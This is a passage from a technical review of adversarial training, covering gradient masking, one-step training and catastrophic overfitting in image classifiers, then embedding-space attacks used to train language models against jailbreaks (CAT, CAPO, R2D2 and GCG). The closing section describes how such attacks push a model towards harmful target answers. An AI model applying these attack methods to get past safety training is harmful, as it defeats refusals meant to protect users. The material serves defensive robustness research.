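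However, some of the thirteen defences failed for reasons that had little to do with gradients. One trained a group of networks to disagree with each other, and nothing in its training objective seemed likely to cause masking. Its designers had reported 48.4% accuracy at radius 0.01 against an attack of ten steps, each a tenth of the radius long. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%. It fell to 0% after repeated runs and a second attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. The gradients had been usable, but the designers' attack had stopped too early. In another case, the attack wasted its allowed perturbation because the designers' loss rewarded changes that did nothing to fool the defence. A large gap between a weak test and a strong one is therefore not enough to diagnose masking.

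Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people, not automated tools, have to design adaptive attacks. They had in mind fixed tools such as AutoAttack, which only partly broke two defences that their own attacks broke completely. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) now tests whether language models can write attacks on published image defences without human help.

### Has the pattern continued?

Gradient masking has recurred, with some of the same mechanisms. The clearest recent case is "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence that Zhang and colleagues re-examined. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, collects predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. Its designers had good reason for confidence. The defence did well against AutoAttack, and when they used an attack to turn a blank image into a cat, the result had cat-like features,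 as it does with many robust models.

On 100 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy and PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. Zhang and colleagues then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the altered images on the real defence, where accuracy fell to 32.6%. EOT lowered this to 27.5%, and more steps, more random draws and a different loss brought it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, their best attack reduced accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%. These figures come from the corrected version of their report, after one of the defence's designers found a bug in an earlier version that allowed changes up to ten times too large.

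Other cases look accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two of the architectures it trained to classify images of ballots. The models were often so confident that their outputs rounded to exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The same rounding problem had made defensive distillation look strong ten years earlier, and a modified loss again got around it. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes masking from label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model on slightly softened labels. Defenders had adopted it to make the loss surface smoother.

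The problem takes a different form in spiking neural networks, whose units either fire or don't. Designers need a smooth stand-in for the missing derivative to train these networks, much as BPDA uses one to attack. Researchers commonly use the same stand-in for both training and attack. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), this can make the attack ineffective, and trying several stand-ins makes the attack much stronger. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) reports gradient obfuscation in networks whose layers learn from local signals, and argues that it doesn't fit any of the three kinds from 2018.

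Some newer defences have held up better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One compression model showed classic gradient masking and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but two that rebuild more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. PGD using the true gradients was the best attack on one of these two, or close to it, as expected if the gradients were informative. However, BPDA sometimes did better at the larger radius of 16/255, so there may be some masking there.

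A few designers still misdirect gradients deliberately, but for a narrower purpose. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who can see only a model's output scores and must estimate gradients from them. The defence held up against EOT and one other adaptive attack. According to the paper, EOT has no special advantage against it because averaging removes random noise but not a consistent bias in the estimated direction. Hiding the gradient can make attacks harder under this threat model, but an attacker with the weights could remove the component that adds the bias and attack the rest of the model.

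## Why does training on one-step attacks produce false robustness?

In 2016, one-step training looked like a success on ImageNet. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on batches that were half clean images and half images altered by a one-step attack. Their attack was a relative of FGSM that moves an image towards y_LL, the class to which the model gives the lowest probability:

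$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

At a radius of 16 on the 255-step brightness scale, accuracy under the one-step attack was 29.5% for an ordinary network and 73.9% for the network trained on it, close to the trained network's 77.6% on clean images. Splitting the same attack into 20 small steps reduced accuracy to 0.7% for the ordinary network and 1.5% for the trained one.

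### Two ways to reach a low loss

Tramèr and colleagues explained this result with the degenerate minimum. If δ₁(θ) is the change that a one-step inner attack finds, a flexible enough network can bring the training loss close to zero with two kinds of weights θ*. Either the model is robust:

$$L(\theta^*, x+\delta_1(\theta^*), y)\;\approx\;\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y)\;\approx\;0$$

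or the attack lands on a harmless point while harmful ones remain in the allowed region:

$$L(\theta^*, x+\delta_1(\theta^*), y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y)$$

Both are global minima of the training objective, so a degenerate solution exists. Whether training will find it is a question for experiments.

A one-dimensional example shows what such a solution could look like. Suppose a single image is changed only along the direction of the attack's first step, and d is the distance moved as a fraction of the radius, so that d = 0 is the original image and d = 1 is the edge of the allowed region. If the loss is 20d(1 − d), its slope is 20 − 40d, which is 20 at the original image. A full step would raise the loss to 20 if that slope held all the way, but the loss at d = 1 is actually 0.

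An attack with steps of 0.25 finds the peak of the loss in two steps. The first reaches d = 0.25, where the loss is 3.75 and the slope is still positive. The second reaches d = 0.5, where the loss is 5 and the slope is zero, so the attack stops. A cross-entropy loss of 5 means that the model gives the right answer a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so it almost certainly misclassifies the image. A training loop that takes only full steps would record a loss of 0 for this image and would not correct the high loss around d = 0.5.

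Real networks show a similar shape. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and another with PGD, then plotted each network's average loss against the size of an FGSM change to the input. The loss rose steadily with the size of the change for the PGD-trained network, but not for the FGSM-trained one. At iteration 4,000 of FGSM training, FGSM and PGD attacks raised the loss by similar amounts, but by iteration 60,000 PGD raised it far more.

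### How the trained model weakens the attack

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in the Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. They divided the loss reached by the one-step attack by the loss reached by an iterative attack, which stood in for the unknown maximum. The ratio was 19% on an undefended Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to the input, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

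The gradients were larger on average in the adversarially trained model (0.17) than in the undefended one (0.10). Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the original image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. In defensive distillation, by contrast, gradients are masked because they round to zero. Rescaling the outputs would not fix the masking caused by curvature.

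Attacks transferred from another model exposed the weakness. The trained model misclassified 26.6% of images altered using its own gradients, but 36.3% of images altered using the gradients of an undefended Inception v4. Earlier black-box experiments by Papernot and colleagues had also found that attackers did better with less knowledge of the model.

The experiment also included the reverse test, in which images altered using the trained model's gradients were shown to undefended models. An undefended Inception ResNet v2 misclassified 38.0% of the images made with an undefended Inception v3, but only 30.8% of those made with the trained one. This is the most direct evidence for the degenerate minimum, because it shows that the attack produced less harmful images when it used the trained model's gradients. If training had only taught the model to resist a particular kind of harmful image,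 those images should still have fooled undefended models just as often.

Tramèr and colleagues then repaired the attack by adding a random step of size α before the gradient step, to get away from the sharply curved area around the image:

$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(z),\quad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

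Adding a random step before the gradient step still requires only one gradient. With the random step's size α set to half the radius, the least-likely-class version of this attack raised the adversarially trained model's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step helped more than a first step based on the model's own gradient. On undefended models, the two-step attack was stronger, as expected.

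Training on the repaired attack did not solve the problem. A digit classifier trained on it reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found a second fault in one-step training. Models trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images much more accurately than clean ones. Because the attack made images easier to classify, they concluded that its perturbations revealed the label.

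FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes depends on the label. A linear classifier shows how direct this can be. Let the two labels be y = +1 and y = −1, and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), where w is the vector of weights. Its gradient with respect to x is a positive number times −y w, so

$$\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L) = -\,\varepsilon\, y \cdot\operatorname{sign}(w)$$

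FGSM therefore adds one fixed pattern to every image in one class and the opposite pattern to every image in the other. A network with enough layers could learn to recognise the pattern and read the label from it. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe one-step changes are still simple and predictable enough for a model to recognise.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked when the model correctly classifies an altered image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it took many steps, presumably because the images it produced were more varied. The paper therefore advises against testing with FGSM and suggests replacing the true label with the model's most likely prediction.

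Label leaking had probably gone unnoticed because it was slight on small datasets. An adversarially trained digit classifier from 2014 had at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

Label leaking can't explain the main failure, though. The attack behind the 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet targets the least likely class and never uses the true label, yet the trained model's accuracy still collapsed under the iterative version. Removing the true label from the attack stops label leaking from inflating the measured accuracy, but the model can still learn to misdirect the attack.

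### Ensemble adversarial training

If the fault arises because the weights θ influence the attack, one remedy is to compute the attack on a model that training cannot change. Ensemble adversarial training does this for part of the data. Tramèr and colleagues took several ordinary, already trained networks with fixed weights. For each batch, they ran the one-step attack on either the model being trained or one of the fixed networks, chosen at random. When the attack runs on a fixed network with weights φ, the training loss is L(θ, x + δ₁(φ), y), where θ appears only once, so the model can't lower this loss by weakening the attack.

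One-step accuracy seems to be a poor guide to robustness. With three fixed networks, Inception v3's error under its own one-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, but its worst error across a range of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. The one-step attack achieved 18% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7% and almost back to the undefended level. Two gradient steps again made a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step, another sign that the gradients had become informative.

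An Inception ResNet v2 trained in the same way placed first of 70 entries in the first development round of a 2017 competition, in which attackers could not see the defending models. An attacker with the weights could still defeat such models, and their error rates under iterative attacks were similar to those of the model trained the old way. Images that fool a fixed network are not necessarily the worst ones for the model in training, so the model can learn to handle them without becoming robust to the worst case. Decoupling the attack from the model in training reduced the masking, but it couldn't provide the stronger training examples needed for robustness in this threat model.

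### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2020 most researchers had given up on one-step training, but PGD training required a lot of computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that a small change could make FGSM training work. They started each attack at a random point anywhere in the allowed region, took one gradient step of size α, and moved any pixel that had left the region back to its edge. The earlier random-step attack had used a more restricted starting point and a shorter gradient step.

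They trained CIFAR-10 models at radius 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Inner attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
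| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues say the random-start method is as effective as PGD training. It trails by about 4.6 points in their table, but FGSM training took 12 minutes and PGD training took 69. Their results also show that one-step training can produce real robustness. For small digit classifiers, they calculated exactly what share of test images no allowed change would affect. At radius 0.1, this was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. The calculation covers every allowed change, so masked gradients can't inflate the result.

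The zeros in the table come from what they named catastrophic overfitting, in which a model that has become reasonably robust loses all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the collapse, because the collapsed models did as well on them as the working ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one collapse in detail. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary FGSM at radius 8/255 and measured it on test images throughout. For the first 22 or so epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step was nearly as good as many. Around epoch 23, these measurements changed together:

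| Measurement | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In this run, training first moved towards the robust solution, then switched abruptly to the degenerate one. Anyone who watched only the FGSM accuracy would have seen it double. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse for a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, and describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack.

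Detecting catastrophic overfitting takes little compute. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and stopped training when accuracy against the attack suddenly fell. The saved models had some robustness, but their clean accuracy was considerably lower, at about 71% for the two models in the paper's table that were stopped early.

### Why do random starts help?

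Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training images more varied. FGSM from the original image moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε, unless the pixel's gradient is zero. It therefore tests only the corners of the allowed region, and the model may learn to be robust only there. In support of this, they found that PGD attacks on a collapsed model tended to settle on changes smaller than ε, while attacks on a working model mostly went to the edge of the region.

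Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten steps of PGD during training and then moving every result to a corner. Models trained only on corners reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. So corners are enough for robust training if the attack takes several steps to choose them.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average change shorter. A pixel that starts near the edge and moves further out gets pulled back, and one that starts on the far side doesn't reach the edge at all. For a random start and a step of size α, they derived the root-mean-square change per pixel:

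$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, this comes to about 0.89ε, or 7/255 at the usual radius. The slope at an image predicts the loss better over a shorter distance. In the one-dimensional example, a single step of 0.6 instead of 1 would land at a loss of 4.8, close to the peak. With early stopping, FGSM training from the original image with the step cut to 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for training with random starts.

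The shorter change accounts well for the original random-start method, but less well for N-FGSM, a 2022 method that starts from points up to 2ε away and doesn't pull the result back into the allowed region. If the direction of the gradient step is unrelated to the starting noise, N-FGSM's root-mean-square change is about 1.5ε, which is longer than plain FGSM's. N-FGSM still resists collapse better than plain FGSM, so noise must do more than shorten the change.

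*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation: random starts help a model recover from a collapse. In its experiment, a model was trained using FGSM without random starts, with a switch to PGD for a few batches whenever overfitting appeared. The model collapsed and recovered several times but remained robust, while ordinary random-start training collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

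The explanations differ, but the limits of the remedy are fairly clear. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 6/255 and random starts extended this to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was zero at 10/255. Longer training also brings the problem back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM also collapses at larger radii.

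### Keeping the gradients aligned

FGSM relies on the gradient staying the same throughout the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far this holds by taking the gradient at an image and at a random point η away from it, and computing the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

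An alignment of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Alignment was already 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first. After the collapse, the gradient at an image carried almost no information about the gradient at nearby points.

Researchers reproduced the collapse in a very small network, with a single layer of four filters, to see what changes inside. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and its weights kept growing. A tiny random change to the image was enough to switch many of the filter's outputs on or off, which changed the gradient. When the researchers set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

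Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to one minus the alignment. At radius 16/255, FGSM training with GradAlign reached 28.88% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.00% for FGSM training with or without random starts and 33.24% for training with ten PGD steps. The penalty made FGSM training about three times slower, which uses up much of the time saved by taking one step.

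A penalty on gradients could produce a new kind of masking, so they also ran AutoAttack. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 47.58% under PGD to 44.54%, in line with the usual drop of two or three points for models without masking. At 16/255 it fell further, to 20.56%, so PGD had somewhat overstated robustness at that radius, but the model was still far from collapse. Vivek and Babu used a related penalty that keeps the model's raw outputs similar on one-step and multi-step adversarial images.

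### Overfitting to a fixed step size

The most recent account of the collapse, by Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) in *SORA*, focuses on the size of the step. They took a collapsed model trained with FGSM at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM changes of other sizes in the same direction. Its accuracy was high for a change of 6/255 but dropped sharply for the smaller change of 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the model has low loss around the distance where the training attack always lands, but not between there and the original input. This is the same hump in the loss as in the one-dimensional example, here in a real network.

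It also gives a reason why FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy after a collapse. The region where the model gives the right answer grows larger around the altered image than around the original, so the attack moves the image to where the model is more likely to be right. Teymourian and colleagues argue that training should vary the size of the change.

Kurakin and colleagues noticed in 2016 that training at one fixed ε made networks robust only at that ε, so they drew a random ε for each training image. Their model then had about 74% accuracy under one-step attacks at every ε they tested from 2 to 16, but its accuracy still fell to 1.5% under the iterative attack. Varying ε alone was evidently not enough, at least for their attack and their mix of clean and altered images.

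To detect the collapse early, Teymourian and colleagues propose a measure called PertAlign. It compares the gradient at the point x′ where the attack starts with the gradient at the point where it lands:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)\big)$$

GradAlign compares gradients along a random direction, while PertAlign compares them along the direction of the attack, where the loss tends to curve most. PertAlign also adds almost no computation. The attack has already computed the first gradient, and the second comes from extending the backward pass that updates the weights by one layer to reach the input. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 20 at the start of the full step and −20 at the end, so PertAlign is −1. In a collapsing network, it drops towards zero.

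In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign and GradAlign's measure both began to fall at batch 3,775, while the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated only around batch 3,825. PertAlign therefore gave no earlier warning than GradAlign's measure in that run, and its advantage was that it took less compute.

Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Suppose the loss along the attack direction p is a quadratic curve, and call the gradients before and after a step of size α g and g′. The loss then peaks at

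$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \dfrac{p^{\top} g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}}$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. In the one-dimensional example, a trial step of 0.1 changes the slope from 20 to 16. The ratio is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, exactly where the loss peaks.

A real loss is not quadratic, so SORA uses the formula more loosely. It replaces the α in the numerator with a small constant, averages the ratio over recent batches, and caps the step at 2ε. If the ratio is 1 or more, it uses the cap. It then draws a separate random step between zero and α* for each colour value of each pixel. Because SORA adds these steps to a random start and doesn't project the result back into the allowed region, training images can lie up to 3ε from the originals.

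The tests used PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All the models were trained with a perturbation radius of 8/255. AAER, one of the methods compared, adds a penalty during training when attacks lower the loss instead of raising it.

| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
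| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The difference on PathMNIST is very large, but part of it may come from tuning. The other methods used their designers' recommended settings, mostly for CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for several competitors and found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets. On ImageNet-100, SORA is only 1.38 points more robust than AAER, though its clean accuracy is nine points higher.

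SORA had 45.56% accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD, about ten points more than under AutoAttack. The gap was usually two or three points on CIFAR-10, where PGD used 50 steps and ten restarts. The PGD figure alone would have overstated SORA's robustness on PathMNIST, but the gap doesn't prove that SORA masks its gradients, because ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack.

SORA's ablation, which removes one part at a time, suggests that the choice of step size matters most. Removing it lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while limiting the step size more tightly lowered accuracy to 34.08%. Removing the random sampling of steps lowered accuracy by only 0.21 points, which is surprising under the theory that too little variety causes the collapse. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout training, so the adaptive rule can't have contributed much there.

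### How many steps are enough?

The number of steps needed depends on the radius. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with two PGD steps gave 48.43% accuracy under attack, close to the 50.04% from ten steps. At 16/255, two steps gave an average of 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs, so some runs must have collapsed while others kept a fair amount of robustness. Ten steps gave 33.24%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, two steps were again enough at 8/255 but unreliable at 12/255.

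With a larger radius, the loss can curve more between the original image and the edge of the perturbation region. Adding GradAlign to two-step training at 16/255 raised its accuracy to 29.80%, which supports the view that unreliable gradients were responsible. The length of training matters too, since several one-step methods collapsed only after many epochs. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) found no collapse over 200 epochs with seven PGD steps. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) points out that each extra step needs another gradient, so the computation for training grows in proportion to the number of steps.

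No fixed number of steps rules out a degenerate minimum in principle. Suppose the loss along the attack direction had two humps, each with a peak of 5, and was zero at d = 0, 0.5 and 1. An attack that starts at the original image and takes steps of 0.5 can only land on those three points, so it would miss the higher loss between them. But to defeat this attack, the model would have to learn a more complicated shape than the one that defeats a one-step attack, and do so for a whole training set. Random starts and smaller steps make that harder still. This is presumably why multi-step training rarely has this fault in practice.

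*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) argues that training with PGD can produce false robustness. The paper tests a digit classifier trained with PGD to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, using attacks that instead limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images to 4. Under this limit, ordinary PGD left 92.8% accuracy, while an attack that averaged gradients over random noise around the image left 0.0%.

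That is strong evidence of masking, but only outside the threat model used in training. When Li and colleagues ran the same noise-averaging attack under the original limit of 0.3 per pixel, the model kept 91.3% accuracy, about the same as under PGD. They also didn't see similar results on CIFAR-10. Their experiment shows that robustness to one kind of change can look like robustness to another, but it provides little evidence about whether PGD training fails against the kind of change it trains on.

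Multi-step training has a separate problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images declines gradually as training continues, rather than collapsing suddenly under stronger attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a slight decline of this kind in models trained with GradAlign for more than 30 epochs, but those models did not collapse even after 200 epochs.

The clearer failures of multi-step training come from networks whose design obstructs the inner attack, such as the thermometer encoding model. In ordinary image classifiers, seven or ten small steps have usually been enough at the standard radius. That evidence comes from pixel inputs and long-tested radii, so it doesn't directly tell us how many steps other inputs need, such as language model embeddings.

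## How are language models trained against embedding attacks?

A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can take about 10⁹⁰ forms, so searching for a good one at every training step takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced two training algorithms, CAT and CAPO, that attack the embeddings instead. Both use a ten-step inner attack.

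### The inner attack

Each training example consists of a harmful prompt x, a harmful target answer ŷ and a safe answer y. The prompts come from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing chat models, and the safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The attack adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token i in the prompt, and the straight-line length of each δᵢ may be at most ε. Starting from some δ, it repeats the step

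$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

where f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the target answer when δ shifts the prompt's embeddings. The inner attacks of image classification mostly push the model away from the right answer, wherever that leads. This attack pulls the model towards one particular wrong answer, which makes it a targeted attack.

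The sign in the formula comes from the fast gradient sign method, which limits the change to each pixel separately, whereas the limit here applies to the length of a whole vector. A signed step changes each of the vector's k entries by α, so the step has length α√k, and ten steps cover a distance of at most 10α√k. If that distance is less than ε, the attack can't reach the edge of the allowed region, however informative the gradients are.

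Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings. Their main text and their appendix give different fractions for two of the five models:

| Model | ε in the main text | ε in the appendix, CAT | ε in the appendix, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2B) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | not trained |
| Llama2-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | not trained |
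| Zephyr-7B | 0.075 | 0.075 | not trained |

The discrepancy matters when testing a model at its training radius. If CAT trained Gemma at 0.3, a test at 0.1 would cover only the inner part of the region used in training.

All of these radii are small compared with the distances between tokens. If two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, replacing one with the other moves the vector by 1.41 times its length, which is almost five times the largest radius in the table and 28 times the smallest. A suffix also adds tokens that the training prompt didn't contain. So even a perfect inner attack would leave most text attacks outside the region that training covers, and robustness to them has to come from generalisation. Some robustness does seem to generalise, since Xhonneux and colleagues report large drops in the success rate of GCG, the suffix attack.

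### CAT

Once the inner attack has returned a δ, CAT computes three losses and adjusts the weights to lower their sum:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term, the toward loss, is low when the model is likely to refuse. The second, the away loss, is low when the target answer is unlikely. The third is a utility loss on an ordinary request x_u and its answer y_u, with no attack. It is meant to stop the model from refusing everything. CAT uses seven ordinary conversations for every harmful prompt.

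The logarithm in the away loss has no lower limit, so training can go on lowering it for ever. In early experiments it tended to dominate the objective, and some models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs. When a loss L′ falls below its cut-off c, CAT replaces it with

$$0.999\,c + 0.001\,L'$$

which shrinks its gradient to a thousandth. (The formula in the paper has the inequality the other way round, which would flatten high losses instead of low ones. But the appendix describes clamping low values, and CAPO's settings make sense only on that reading.) The usual cut-offs are 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. If f is the probability of the whole answer, the away loss almost stops mattering once the target's probability is below e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. The toward loss almost stops mattering once the probability of the refusal exceeds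 e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%.

These settings can make a model less useful. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, used a language model to judge how often a model's answers to ordinary requests beat those of an older model. Vicuna won 76.86% of the time before CAT and 23.60% after CAT with the original cut-offs. Looser cut-offs of 1.0 and −3 raised this to 36.66%. The same change made almost no difference to Llama-2 and lowered Llama-3.1's score, so probably no single setting suits every model.

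CAT trains the model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to existing layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xhonneux and colleagues apply LoRA to the linear layers, which presumably leaves the embedding table unchanged. That would prevent the model from defeating the attack by making its embeddings larger, as Goodfellow and colleagues' networks did with their hidden values. Fu and Wang do apply LoRA to the embedding layer, so their models could in principle defeat the attack this way.

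### CAPO

CAPO does without the ordinary conversations. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method for training a model to prefer one of two answers, and it keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ₀, as a reference. For each harmful prompt it computes

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

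and the loss is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when h = 2. If the original model, given the plain prompt, is equally likely to refuse and to give the target answer, the trained model under attack should be e² (about 7.4) times as likely to refuse as to give the target answer. The loss rises if the ratio is higher or lower than this, so CAPO has a built-in stopping point and needs no cut-offs. Xhonneux and colleagues also credit the reference model with keeping the trained model from refusing everything.

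The reference model gets the prompt without the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that attacking the reference model's input too made training unstable in a closely related method. They suspect that the reference probabilities roughly indicate how likely a refusal should be, and that an attack on the reference model would distort them.

### What an inner attack costs

The main argument for embedding attacks is the price of the alternative. R2D2, an earlier method from the team behind HarmBench, uses nearly the same three losses as CAT but runs GCG as its inner attack. Xhonneux and colleagues measure cost by counting the forward and backward passes on each input. Each of R2D2's GCG steps needs one forward and one backward pass to shortlist tokens, then 512 more forward passes to try out candidates. R2D2 takes five such steps at each update of the weights:

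$$5\times(512+1)+5 = 2{,}570 \text{ passes}$$

The inner attack of CAT and CAPO takes ten steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, for a total of 20 passes. A single inner attack therefore uses 128.5 times less compute.

For a whole run, Xhonneux and colleagues also count the passes that compute the training losses: one for each ordinary conversation and two for each harmful prompt, because the toward and away losses need one each. R2D2's batches hold 224 ordinary conversations and 32 harmful prompts, and it makes 2,000 updates:

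$$\big[(224 + 2\cdot 32 + 32\cdot 513\cdot 5) + (224 + 2\cdot 32 + 32\cdot 5)\big]\cdot 2{,}000 = 165{,}632{,}000$$

The first bracket counts forward passes and the second backward passes. CAPO uses 64 harmful prompts per batch, no ordinary conversations and 360 updates, with equal numbers of forward and backward passes:

$$2\cdot(2\cdot 64 + 64\cdot 10)\cdot 360 = 552{,}960$$

CAT attacks only eight prompts per batch but makes 780 updates, which comes to 234,000 passes. (This figure assumes 54 ordinary conversations per batch. The seven-to-one mix implies 56, which would make it 237,120.)

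| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per inner attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Inner attacks in the whole run | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

R2D2 therefore takes about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and about 708 times as many as CAT. This is partly because each of its attacks takes more passes, and partly because it runs almost three times as many attacks as CAPO and ten times as many as CAT.

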